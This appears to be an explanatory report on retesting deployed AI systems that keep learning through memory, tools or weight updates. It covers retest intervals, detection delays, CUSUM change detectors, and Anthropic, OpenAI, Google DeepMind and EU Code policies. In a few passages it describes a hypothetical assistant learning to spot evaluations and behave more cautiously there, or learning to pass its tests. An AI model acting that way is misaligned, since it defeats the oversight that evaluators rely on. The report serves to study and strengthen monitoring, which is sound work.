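# Retesting deployed AI systems that keep learning: intervals, triggers, sampling, attribution and audit access

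## Why a safety test goes out of date when the deployed system keeps learning

A hazardous capability test checks whether an AI system could materially help someone cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute run them too. But some systems keep changing after release. They store notes about their users, save procedures that worked, acquire tools or, so far mainly in research, update the neural network itself. After six months, the system a person uses may therefore differ from the one the testers examined. This is the reason for reassessment, which means running the tests again on a system already in use.

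Such a test measures specific dangerous capabilities rather than general ability. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), counts a capability as dangerous when it weakens an obstacle between a particular actor and a particular harm. Testers therefore have to specify the actor, the harm, what the actor already has and what would still be missing. Two biology results in the guide show why these details matter. Nonexperts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using mid-2025 models, found no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage work itself.

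Test results also depend on elicitation, the effort testers make, through prompts, tools or training, to bring out the most a system can do. CSIS points out that performance varies substantially with prompts, tools, time, the user's expertise and the scaffold, which is the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions, planning loops and access to files. Weak elicitation makes a system look safer than it is. Testing a system that keeps learning is harder still, because months of ordinary use may supply instructions and worked examples that no tester thought to provide.

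### Three levels of learning

All pre-release testing assumes that the system tested is the system used. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, a position paper of May 2026, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues split this into two assumptions. The first is that a given input will produce the same distribution of outputs next month as today, and the second is that this distribution will be the same for every user. Neither assumption holds when the system keeps learning after release.

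Pacchiardi and colleagues sort such learning into three levels, according to where the change is stored. In-context learning lasts for a single session, as information accumulates over the conversation and alters the replies. In storage-based learning, the system writes to an external store that it can read in later sessions, while the network's weights (the numbers set by training) stay fixed. Examples include chatbot memory, saved agent skills and agents that edit their own files. In parameter-based learning, experience after release changes the weights or the agent's architecture, and the change persists. A product can combine all three. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider only change that happens by itself, so they leave out new versions from the developer and one-off fine-tuning (extra training that a user starts), which somebody has to decide on.

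Their notation makes it easier to see what a test result covers. Let $z_{s,t}$ be the internal state of the system after turn $t$ of session $s$. The state can include past inputs and outputs, memories, weights and other settings. Each turn brings an input $x_{s,t}$, an output $y_{s,t}$ and some feedback $r_{s,t}$ from the environment, and an update rule turns these into the next state. At any moment the system draws its output to an input $x$ from the distribution

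$$p(\,\cdot \mid z_{s,t},\, x).$$

In a frozen system, $z_{s,t} = z_{0,0}$ for every $s$ and $t$, so the output distribution depends only on $x$, and a test run in January is still valid in December. With in-context learning only, $z$ changes during a session and returns to $z_{0,0}$ when the next one starts. With storage, part of $z$ carries over into the next session. With parameter-based learning, the weights in $z$ change as well.

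A pre-release test samples outputs at $z_{0,0}$, or at states not far from it, since testers run long conversations and multi-step agent tasks. Users with half a year of accumulated memory get outputs from other states, which differ from user to user. An instance is a particular user's or organisation's running copy of an AI system. Its adapted state is everything it has acquired since release that affects its behaviour: memory, skills, tools, settings and any changed weights. This is roughly the difference between $z_{s,t}$ and $z_{0,0}$, plus the tools and permissions that Pacchiardi and colleagues list separately as "affordances".

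### How ordinary use can outdate a result

Fazl Barez, who co-wrote that paper, had used the example of an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (January 2026). Before release, testers find that it refuses to write malware, has limited ability to help exploit known vulnerabilities, and writes secure code by default. After release, its weights update whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions.

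Over six months, CodeBot may change in two separate ways without anyone attacking it. It may learn more about exploiting vulnerabilities from security researchers who discuss them with it for legitimate reasons. It may also start to refuse less often, because it learns from user satisfaction and most users who object to a refusal are developers trying to get work done, which teaches it that people who push back are usually legitimate.

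CodeBot could become better at writing exploits and still refuse as firmly as before, or become more compliant without learning anything new about exploits. Pacchiardi and colleagues make the same distinction between capabilities, what a system can do, and propensities, what it tends to do. A retest that records only whether CodeBot produced a working exploit confuses the two, because a refusal can hide a new skill, and a new success may mean only that CodeBot refuses less firmly. Barez adds a third possibility, which is worse for testers. The system might learn to recognise the formal, systematic style of an evaluation and behave more cautiously there than in everyday use.

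Barez concludes that a bioweapons evaluation of CodeBot, an invented system, stays valid until the next version if CodeBot is frozen, but has a "half-life" if it keeps learning. The term is figurative, and Barez gives no measured rate at which results decay.

The evidence that real systems drift in this way is uneven. For in-context learning it is fairly direct. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite work in which language models lose accuracy in long contexts and their safeguards weaken over a conversation until users can get round them. For stored memory and changing weights, they argue mostly by analogy with deliberate training. Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of misbehaviour has produced misbehaviour in broader contexts. Rewarding a "Nerdy" conversational personality made one model mention goblins more often. Including computer code in a model's original training data improved its reasoning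 in ordinary language. These cases make it plausible that learning one thing affects how a model handles others, but none of them is a deployed instance that gained a hazardous skill through ordinary use. Some of the best documented drift makes models less capable. Fine-tuning in one domain often makes a model worse at others, so a reassessment may well find a weaker system than the one that shipped.

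Developers already test fine-tuned versions of a model, and versions without refusal training, to find out what it could do in the wrong hands. If these tests bring out more capability than any user's instance will ever acquire, the old results still hold as an upper bound. Pacchiardi and colleagues answer that such tests take no account of what a specific deployment will teach the system. The upper-bound argument has some force for stored memory, because the testers had the same weights and could in principle have put the same notes into the prompt. But they would have had to think of those notes, and a file of techniques that an agent built up over months of trial and error on one company's software is hard to guess in advance. The argument is weaker for changed weights, because the testers never had the resulting network.

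### Whether memory counts

Barez would not call the memory case continual learning, because when ChatGPT recalls a name or reads an uploaded file, it looks something up without changing its weights. Barez thinks the distinction matters for safety because someone who finds a harmful document in a store can delete it, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a network's weights. Pacchiardi and colleagues, including Barez, do count memory as continual learning.

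The following sections use the wider definition of learning, which includes changes to a system's memory as well as its weights. Memory is easier to repair, but that helps only after somebody has found the problem, and the purpose of retesting is to find it. When a system gains a new ability, its earlier test result is equally out of date whether the ability comes from its notes or its weights. Under the wider definition, the problem has existed since chatbots gained memory. Under the narrow definition, it is mostly still ahead. Barez wrote in January 2026 that continual learning at scale had not arrived for frontier models and was probably still some way off.

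### What assistants and agents keep in late 2026

The large consumer assistants now commonly keep memories across sessions. OpenAI distinguishes three generations of memory in ChatGPT, from the saved memories of 2024 to Dreaming V3 in 2026. The older system relied on users to manage updates by hand. The new one updates memories automatically in the background, using the chat history, according to the technology site Thurrott. Gangwar (2026), in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you*, reported in June that the rollout had begun with paying subscribers in the United States and that free users would follow within weeks. Google's Gemini also stores information about its users. In November, Ellis (2026), in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, described a new summary page where users can inspect and remove this information.

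Much of this stored memory is harmless, such as a user's diet. The memory of coding agents is closer to skill. According to the newsletter Engineer's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code saves notes on build commands, debugging patterns and preferred approaches as it works. The feature is on by default. It keeps the notes in a directory for each project and loads the first 200 lines of an index file into every new session. If stored memory ever changes a score on a cyberattack test, notes like these seem a more likely cause than personal details about a user.

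Each project in the Claude app has a separate memory, the programmer Simon Willison notes, so a single user's account can hold several instances that have learned different things. In products for businesses, by contrast, several agents can share the same memory. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes such shared memory stores, which let an agent start work with lessons from tasks it never performed.

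Personal agents go further, because they have their own computers and keep running between conversations. OpenAI launched its agents, called dots, in September 2026. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says that a dot starts with context from ChatGPT memory and learns how its user likes to work. The Japanese text of the launch post, *dots のご紹介* (2026), says that a dot learns continuously from feedback, picking up the user's preferences, way of thinking and standards. Meta's rival agent, Muse, appeared the same month. Meta's *Introducing Muse* promises an agent that learns from conversations, remembers details a person mentioned only once, and forgets specific things on request.

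It is harder to establish whether any of these products changes the weights for an individual user. "Continuous learning from feedback" could mean either stored notes or weight updates, although the help page's reference to ChatGPT memory suggests notes, and elsewhere the companies describe storage. There is clearer evidence of changes to the weights that all users share. Meta lets people opt out of having their Muse interactions train its AI models, which implies that other people's interactions may do so, and Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has retrained its Composer model on data from live use as often as every five hours. This kind of training produces a new shared model, which a developer can in principle test before release, though five hours leaves little time for testing. Separate weights for each user still seem to be a research topic. Pacchiardi and colleagues classed weight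 modification after release as one in May, and no mainstream assistant is known to maintain separate weights for each user. One could do so without the public knowing, however, since, as Barez complains, companies disclose little about how often the models behind their products change.

### Six decisions

Ideally, someone would test a learning system after every change. Pacchiardi and colleagues judge this infeasible for systems that adapt often and differently for each user, and would rather study how instances develop in simulated use and forecast the rest. If a hypothetical ten million instances each changed once a day, a full test after each change would mean ten million test runs a day. Anyone who wants to test real instances can therefore test only some of them some of the time, and has six things to decide.

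A retesting scheme can set fixed dates or name triggers, which are events or measured changes that require reassessment before the next date. CSIS wants government agencies that buy frontier systems to require both recurring evaluations and reassessment after material changes in performance. Barez suggests a limit on how far a system may drift from its tested state.

Testing a random sample of instances shows how the system behaves for typical users, but it will probably miss a dangerous capability that only a handful of unusual instances have.

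Tests on a live instance would leave traces in its memory, and Barez warns that a system that learns from its evaluations may learn to pass them. Testers therefore need a snapshot, a saved copy of the adapted state that they can restore and examine elsewhere. They may not always be able to get one. Meta has announced a version of Muse in which only the user holds the key to the data, so Meta could not read it.

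The most important property to consider when choosing which test to run is sensitivity, the probability that a test flags an instance that has the dangerous capability. A test with a hypothetical sensitivity of 0.8 misses one dangerous instance in five. Sensitivity depends on how well the testers elicit the capability and on how much of the instance's state they restored. If a capability exists only in an instance's notes, a test on a fresh copy without those notes cannot find it, however good the questions are.

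A higher score than last time may come from the instance's memory, a new tool, an update to the base model (the trained network as the developer released it), or testers who have become better at their job. Each cause needs a different remedy. For example, deleting a memory file helps if the gain came from memory, but not if it came from a base model update.

The developer usually holds the weights, the memory stores and the logs, so an outside auditor who wants to test an adapted instance has to ask the developer for a copy. The auditor then has to find a way to confirm that the copy matches what the user has.

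## Retesting at fixed intervals

Under a fixed interval, testers retest a system on set dates, whether or not anything seems to have changed. Most published intervals are about six months, and none is derived from how fast a system learns. Such a derivation takes only a few lines and shows what testers would need to know to judge whether an interval is short enough.

### How long the interval can be

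Suppose that testers examine a snapshot of an instance and find its capability some distance $m$ below the level they regard as dangerous. This distance is the safety margin. If the capability grows at a steady rate $g$, the instance becomes dangerous after a time $m/g$, and the next test result has to arrive by then. If testers take a snapshot every $T$ months and need $L$ months to get a result from it, the next result arrives at $T + L$. So

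$$T + L \le \frac{m}{g}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad T \le \frac{m}{g} - L.$$

In an invented example, the instance would be dangerous if it became twice as capable, so the margin is one doubling. Its capability doubles every four months, and a round of testing takes one month. The margin therefore lasts four months, and the interval can be at most three. Testing on a snapshot taken at month three finishes at month four, just as the instance becomes dangerous. If the developer then needs two weeks to restrict access, $L$ must include those two weeks too, which reduces the maximum interval to two and a half months.

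Sometimes no interval is short enough. On the same figures, an instance a quarter of a doubling below the dangerous level will reach that level in one month, which is as long as the test takes, so the developer would have to restrict the instance during the test. The permitted interval also depends on the latest result. It is seven months for an instance two doublings below the dangerous level, three months at one doubling and one month at half a doubling. A fixed interval therefore also needs a rule for what happens when a test finds less than $m$ remaining.

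Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a similar rule. The company defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each one. The gap allows for models that might reach the critical level before the next assessment. If progress speeds up (a higher $g$) and the gap no longer suffices, Google DeepMind may test more often (a shorter $T$) or adjust the thresholds (a larger $m$). But the framework gives no figure for the gap, the rate or the interval, so an outsider cannot check whether they are consistent. The company may also respond to an alert by updating the threshold, if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level.

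The same formula gives the margin required for a chosen interval, $m \ge g(T + L)$. With a six-month interval, one month of testing and a score that doubles every four months, the margin must be at least 1.75 doublings, so a system would pass only if it scored below about 30% of the dangerous level.

Current methods may not be able to measure a margin that precisely. An early version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, called for a sixfold buffer between the models the company tested and the point of danger. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) reproduces an October 2024 admission that its evaluations in one domain had not aimed to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not predict buffers with confidence. It had relied on empirical observations and rough predictions. That buffer also concerned further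 scaling of a model, which the developer controls, whereas nobody has the same control over what millions of separate instances write in their notes.

If weak elicitation made the testers in the example miss half a doubling of capability, the true margin would last two months and the interval should have been one month, not three. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. This assumption is sensible, but it makes the interval harder to justify, because a lower bound on capability gives only an upper bound on the margin, and a safe interval requires a lower bound.

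### Why the fastest learner should set the interval

Instances of the same model learn at different speeds. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that capability doubles every eight months on average and every four months in the fastest instance. If capability starts one doubling below the dangerous level and testing takes a month, an interval based on the average rate would be seven months. The fastest instance becomes dangerous after four months, but the test result that would reveal this arrives after eight, so for four months its user has a dangerous system that is still considered safe under the schedule.

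The growth rate $g$ has to be that of the fastest instance, or an upper bound on it, rather than an average, because slow instances do not offset fast ones. An assistant that has learned only its owner's diet does not reduce the harm that another instance could help an attacker cause.

The fastest learner among ten million instances is probably faster than the fastest among the thousand that somebody has measured, so intervals based on the measured ones will tend to be too long. Testing every instance as often as the fastest learner needs is safe but wastes money on the slower ones. A developer could instead set separate intervals for different groups, such as monthly tests for agents that work on security code and twice-yearly tests for ordinary chat assistants. Each group's interval would still have to be based on its fastest learner, and if a chat user took up exploit development, their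 assistant would stay on the twice-yearly schedule until somebody noticed.

### How long a dangerous change stays hidden

Assuming steady growth is convenient but may often be wrong for stored memory. An agent that saves one working procedure, or gains access to one new tool, could improve as much in an afternoon as it would over months under the formula. No realistic interval gives advance warning of such a jump, but a schedule can limit how long it goes unnoticed.

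Let $s$ be the sensitivity of the test, and suppose that the dangerous change is equally likely to happen at any moment between two tests. On average it happens halfway through the interval, so the next test comes $T/2$ later. That test flags the instance with probability $s$. If it fails to, the testers have to wait another $T$ for their next chance. When the results are independent of one another, the first success takes $1/s$ tests on average, so there are on average $1/s - 1$ extra waits of length $T$. Adding the time $L$ that the successful test takes gives

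$$\text{mean delay} = \frac{T}{2} + \left(\frac{1}{s} - 1\right)T + L = T\left(\frac{1}{s} - \frac{1}{2}\right) + L.$$

With a six-month interval, a perfect test detects the change after an average of three months plus $L$, while a test with 50% sensitivity takes an average of nine months plus $L$. The illustrative figures below omit $L$.

| Sensitivity | Mean delay, testing every 3 months | Mean delay, testing every 6 months |
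|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5 months | 3 months |
| 80% | 2.25 months | 4.5 months |
| 50% | 4.5 months | 9 months |
| 25% | 10.5 months | 21 months |

A more sensitive test can be run less often without increasing the mean delay in detection. A test with 80% sensitivity run every six months has the same mean delay as one with 50% sensitivity run every three months.

Anthropic faced this trade-off. Its original policy required evaluations every three months, and it finished one round three days late. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". It also disclosed that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step, though it believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. If that belief was correct, the longer interval probably increased the mean delay. Even if the new tests caught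 every dangerous model, the change would reduce the delay only if the rushed tests had been catching fewer than two in three. Anthropic gave no sensitivity figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether this was the case. Anthropic also made the change because frequent rounds had left its teams less time to improve their methods, a factor the formula leaves out.

Detection can also take much longer than the mean. With 50% sensitivity and a six-month interval, the first three tests miss one dangerous instance in eight, which therefore goes undetected for more than a year.

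Both assumptions behind the formula are optimistic. Results are often not independent, since a test that misses a capability because it lacks the right prompt or the instance's notes will miss it again next time. In the extreme case, a test with 50% sensitivity always catches the same half of the dangerous instances and never catches the rest, so the mean delay is infinite. Changes may not happen at random times either. If a user who knows the schedule adds a dangerous tool just after a test, even a perfect six-monthly test takes six months plus $L$ to find it. The calculation also assumes that testers examine a given instance in every round, which is unlikely when there are millions of instances.

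### What Anthropic has promised

Twelve companies had published safety policies for their most advanced models by December 2025, according to a comparison by METR, an organisation that evaluates such models (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). The wording of these policies matters because a company can promise to report every six months without promising to test that often.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which is no longer in force, required the company to comprehensively assess any new or existing model that was "notably more capable" than the last one it had assessed in this way. A model met that description after either a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency) or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements. Anthropic counted the six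 months by the calendar because it had no metric for how much these improvements added, and so did not know $g$.

The compute condition would have been nearly useless for an instance that learns in use, because the notes an agent saves for one user add nothing to its training compute. The calendar condition was better because testers would have retested an old model with newer elicitation methods, though they would not have tested any user's copy of it.

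Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the fixed dates now apply to reports. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly deployed models, and some internal ones, as they stood on a date no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic also promises to analyse a model outside this schedule if it publicly releases one significantly more capable than any whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. It promises the same, within 30 days, if it finds that an internally deployed model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has analysed.

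The reports must include evaluation results for each model in scope, but the policy sets no limit on the age of those results. Anthropic could therefore publish two reports on time with the same test scores for an unchanged model. It does promise to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations, so it may well rerun some tests. Even new results can be seven months old before the next report replaces them, since a report can describe the situation a month before publication and remain the latest one for six months. Outside reviewers have to examine the reports only in certain cases. The reports cover models, and the policy does not require tests of instances that have accumulated memory.

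### The six-month rule in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's rule comes closer to a duty to retest. It appears in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of a voluntary code that companies can use to meet the AI Act's obligations for the most advanced general-purpose models. Under Measure 7.6, signatories must update their Model Report, the document that justifies a model's risks to the EU's AI Office, after certain events. For any model that is among their most capable on the market, they must also provide an updated report at least every six months. There are three exemptions:

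- The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report or update.
- The company will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer", a defined term in the Code, for each systemic risk the company has identified.

Unless an exemption applies, the report updated at the six-month date must draw on a full risk assessment, in which the company identifies the risks, analyses them (partly through model evaluations), decides whether they are acceptable and reduces them if they are not. Signatories need not duplicate parts of earlier assessments that are "still appropriate", so a company can keep old test results that it can defend. Signatories must also run lighter evaluations throughout a model's life. Each company chooses and justifies the points at which it runs them, and may define those points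 by time.

Elsewhere in the chapter, the European Commission asks for a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation and for capability improvements after the assessment. Those are the right factors for calculating a retesting interval, but the six-month interval applies regardless of the margin.

How the rule applies to a product with memory is debatable. A company whose weights are frozen could claim the first exemption by arguing that only its users' instances have changed, not the model. The chapter supports this reading where it limits its scope to models rather than AI systems. But it also supports a broader reading, since it tells companies to consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the software that a model will be built into, and to monitor their own models inside their own products. New tools would seem to count as changed affordances. The broader reading fits the rule's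 purpose better, because a company can hardly tell from the weights alone whether capabilities have changed. Even under that reading, the company would not have to open any particular user's instance, because it could test a typical configuration.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's schedule follows the EU rule but is worded more loosely. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to explain how it meets the Code and a Californian law. Every six months, OpenAI will "determine whether to update" the Model Report for its most capable models, whereas the Code requires signatories to provide an updated one. OpenAI considers an update unnecessary if capabilities have not *materially* changed, and it leaves out the Code's references to propensities and affordances. An agent that gains a powerful new tool but keeps the same weights might therefore need a new report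 under the Code but not under OpenAI's version of the exemption. The framework is a public summary, so the company's actual practice may be stricter. OpenAI says only that it "may from time to time" conduct lighter evaluations.

OpenAI describes its own approach to severe risks in a separate document, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 because models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds it describes.

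Google DeepMind's framework sets no fixed interval for testing models; its only fixed period is a yearly review of the framework itself. The company carries out a full capability assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. For later versions, it usually checks after each round of post-training whether capabilities have materially increased, and repeats the full assessment if the increase could undermine its case that the risks are acceptable. Unlike a reporting deadline, these rules lead to new tests, but a new version from the developer triggers them, and an instance that learns from its user produces no new version. When it tests, the company tries to add suitable scaffolds to anticipate the systems that people will build with a model, which may capture some of what instances later acquire.

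A retesting schedule for models can also miss an instance that stays in use across several of them. If a company released a more capable model every five months, and each one displaced the last from the company's most capable models, no model would ever reach its six-month date under the EU rule. The company would test each new model before release, but perhaps never with the notes that a user's agent might accumulate over years and carry from one model to the next.

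## Retesting when a change is detected

A fixed schedule can leave a sudden dangerous change undetected for months. A trigger could move the next test up to the week of the change, but only if somebody is measuring something the change affects. Testers can watch how much an instance has learned from, which tools and permissions it has, how it behaves, what has changed inside its network, and what is happening elsewhere. None of these catches every dangerous change, and the easiest ones to watch tend to be the least informative.

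### Counting what goes in

The simplest triggers measure inputs to learning: the computing power spent on further training, the number of weight updates, or the size of the memory store. Developers can collect these figures without reading anyone's notes, which is an advantage because continuous monitoring of individual instances could raise serious privacy concerns (Wilf-Townsend, 2025, *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*).

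A rule such as "retest after 10,000 new memory entries" (an invented figure) would pick out the most heavily used instances, which have probably changed most since testing, but it would miss an instance that had learned one important thing. According to *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026), a single interaction can influence the behaviour of a system with persistent memory long after the original context has disappeared. Memory can also shrink as skill grows, as when an agent replaces its notes on fifty failed attempts with one procedure that works. Counting writes to memory instead of measuring its size avoids this problem, but still gives a recipe the same weight as an exploit.

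Training compute at release is an even worse guide. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both use it to decide which models to regulate, but Wilf-Townsend expects such proxies to become less reliable once models gain abilities while in use.

### New tools, permissions and skills

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes text that shapes an agent's reasoning, such as prompts and memories, from executable items that extend what it can do, such as functions and tool definitions. Executable additions are convenient triggers for retesting because software can log each one as a separate event. They also tend to last, since agents keep tools that prove useful.

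A developer can test such an addition before it takes effect. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) describes a prototype that does this, with robots and other embodied agents as its case study. The prototype first runs the new version of a skill in an isolated sandbox and tests it with normal tasks, simulated tool failures and attempts to exceed its permissions. The new version then runs in "shadow" mode, where both versions receive the same live inputs but only the old one controls what happens, and the software records where the two differ. These checks look for malfunctions and broken rules, but a developer could add a test for hazardous capabilities at the same point.

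Such a trigger misses new uses of existing tools. An agent with a web browser and a command line can already do most of what a computer allows, so it could learn to attack a server without asking for any new permission. The trigger also misses procedures that the agent saves as plain text, which Lin and colleagues would class as memory. An agent that saves skills every day would set off the trigger every day, unless the developer limited the trigger to certain kinds of tool, such as network scanners.

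### Changes in behaviour

Testers can also look for the effects of a change, whatever its cause. Suppose a developer runs the same thirty debugging puzzles every night on a copy of each instance. If scores on these puzzles usually rise with scores on exploit tests, a jump on the puzzles is a reason to run the exploit tests. The puzzles are harmless and easy to grade, and they can reveal a gain whether it came from memory, a tool or the weights.

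Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, allows for monitoring any score computed from completed interactions, such as the refusal rate or the number of user corrections. Live scores need no extra test runs, but they also change when users start asking for different things, whereas a fixed set of tasks keeps the questions the same.

A fixed set measures only what its designers chose. An agent that has learned to break into one company's software may be no better at general puzzles, and one that already solved all thirty cannot score higher. Harmless tasks also give a system nothing to refuse, so they would not detect the weakening refusals of Barez's imaginary CodeBot. Frequent reuse is another problem if the system can learn from the tasks. The *CoLLAS 2025 keynote* (2025), a talk on continual learning, listed cheap, fast evaluations that developers can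 run often without causing overfitting as an open challenge.

### Events elsewhere

A test result can become outdated even if no instance has changed. If researchers publish a better elicitation method, every result obtained with the old method may be too low. An incident involving one instance may also show that the test missed something in all of them. Triggers based on outside events are the only ones that can expose a mistake in the original test, because the others detect changes since that test and rely on its result being correct. But these triggers come late, since an incident can prompt a retest only after it has happened and someone has recognised the AI system's part in it and reported it.

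### What the EU Code asks for

The lighter evaluations in the European Commission's chapter take place at "trigger points". Measure 1.2 suggests defining these by, for example, time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute (the computing power a model uses while answering) or affordances. Its examples do not include stored memory or measured behaviour. The lighter evaluations can be automated and need not meet the Code's standards for full evaluations. Depending on the results, the company extends its assessment or carries out a complete one.

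Measure 7.6 leads directly to a full assessment and an updated Model Report. It applies when a company has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting a model's risks has been "materially undermined". The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

- One of the conditions under which the company said its justification would no longer hold has come about.
- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed or will change materially, for example through further training, additional tools or more inference compute.
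- The model's use, or its integration into AI systems, has changed or will change materially.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- New developments cast doubt on the assessment, for example by materially improving evaluation methods.

The first of these could be the most useful for systems that learn. Every Model Report must list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the company's justification would fail. A company could write there that it will reassess if stored memory raises any tested instance's cyberattack score by a certain amount, but the Code does not require it to choose that condition.

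The deadline for the full assessment depends on whether the change was deliberate. A company that deliberately changes a model must finish the assessment before putting the change on the market. For other changes, it has "a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of them. Switching on a memory feature looks like a deliberate change, which would require an assessment before launch. What the feature then learns from millions of users doesn't look deliberate, so the company would seem to have a reasonable amount of time, starting only when it becomes aware of the change. Measure 3.5 requires companies to monitor their models after release, partly to find out whether a Model Report needs updating. But its suggested methods, which include user feedback, bug bounties and privacy-preserving analysis of logs, are better at finding misuse and faults than new skills that nobody has yet misused.

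### The cumulative sum detector

A measured score varies from day to day even when nothing has changed, so a trigger based on behaviour needs a rule for telling a real gain from noise. A standard one is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Let $x(t)$ be the amount by which an instance's score at check $t$ exceeds its baseline, in standard deviations (a measure of the usual day-to-day variation). The detector keeps a running total that starts at zero:

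$$S(t) = \max\bigl(0,\; S(t-1) + x(t) - k\bigr).$$

The CUSUM test raises an alarm when its running total $S(t)$ exceeds a threshold $h$. Each check subtracts an allowance $k$ so that small random excesses do not build up. The total cannot fall below zero, because otherwise a run of poor scores would make it negative and delay a later alarm.

With $k = 0.5$, $h = 5$ and daily checks, a single lucky score of 2 adds 1.5 to the total, and three ordinary days with $x = 0$ bring it back to zero. A lasting gain of one standard deviation adds 0.5 a day on average, so the total passes 5 after about ten days. A simpler rule that raises an alarm whenever one day's score is at least three standard deviations above the baseline would take about 44 days to detect the same gain, and would also raise slightly more false alarms.

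A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. The figures below are illustrative and come from a standard approximation, with $k = 0.5$ and normally distributed scores that are independent from day to day.

| Threshold $h$ | Average days between false alarms, per instance | False alarms a day among a million instances | Average days to detect a gain of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
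| 4 | 340 | 3,000 | 8 |
| 5 | 940 | 1,100 | 10 |
| 7.35 | 10,000 | 100 | 15 |
| 10 | 140,000 | 7 | 20 |

As the threshold rises, the time between false alarms grows exponentially, while the delay grows only linearly. Theory supports both patterns. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which uses a CUSUM to decide when a model can stop reasoning, gives a rule for choosing the threshold. Setting $h = \log \gamma$ guarantees an average of at least $\gamma$ checks before a false alarm. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025), which applies CUSUM to networks of AI agents, proves that the delay grows at most linearly with the threshold.

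Even a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce 100 false alarms a day, or 36,500 a year, if a developer checked a million instances daily, as in the third row of the table. If one instance a day really became dangerous and the detector caught them all, only about 1 alarm in 101 would be genuine. The developer would therefore need a cheaper second test to decide which alarms warrant a full one. It could also limit the harm while it waits for results. Xie's suggested responses to an alarm include human review, auditing and suspending a specific feature. Pausing the newest tool for a day on each flagged assistant would inconvenience about 100 users in a million.

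Raising the threshold $h$ from 7.35 to 10 cuts false alarms from 100 a day to 7 and delays the detection of large changes by only five days, but it delays the detection of small changes much more. A gain of a quarter of a standard deviation is smaller than the allowance $k$, so the total rises only by chance. The average delay in detecting it is about 520 days with the lower threshold and more than five years with the higher one. The choice of $k$ and $h$ therefore depends on how small a gain could be dangerous, which nobody knows for a set of harmless tasks.

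*KAISEN* (2026) examines the same trade-off in models that predict patients' risk of disease, comparing alarm thresholds of four, six and eight standard deviations. In one group of patients, the strictest threshold produced no false alarms, but it could leave a degraded model scoring patients for longer. The study recommends no default because the right threshold depends on how harmful a delay would be and how burdensome a needless review would be. It also warns that average detection delays usually cover only the changes a detector caught, so a strict detector that misses the hard cases can look faster than it is.

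### How well such detectors work on language models

The table probably understates false alarms because it assumes that an instance's scores are independent. Most of an instance's memory carries over from one day to the next, so high scores are likely to come in runs, which would produce more false alarms. Xie therefore proposes looking for a change in how the score behaves given its past values.

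Experiments on language models have had mixed results. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), a CUSUM that learned its scoring from data took 11 to 13 tokens (word fragments) to detect that a model had begun to make things up, in the cases it caught. A simpler detector with the same false-alarm rate took 31 tokens, and the theoretical minimum was about 1.3.

Detectors did worse when researchers moved them from one model to another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports tests in which rules tuned on GPT-4o mini were applied unchanged to Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. A CUSUM rule found 6 of 18 drifting conversations with Llama and 1 of 18 with Gemma. A simple threshold on another measure found 11 with Llama and 16 with Gemma, but also raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations that had not drifted. These tests measured decline within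 long conversations, not skills gained over months, and used old models. Still, they suggest that a developer would have to recalibrate its detectors whenever it replaced the base model, when many instances might be changing at once.

### Comparing with the last tested state

The baseline for $x(t)$ should be the instance's state at its last full test. If testers compare each day with the day before, a large but gradual change can go undetected. For example, if the instance's score rises steadily by 0.1 standard deviations a day, $x$ is always 0.1 compared with the previous day. This is less than $k = 0.5$, so the total is still zero after 100 days, when the score has risen by ten standard deviations. Compared with the tested state, $x$ is 0.1 on the first day, 0.2 on the second and so on, and the total passes 5 on day 15.

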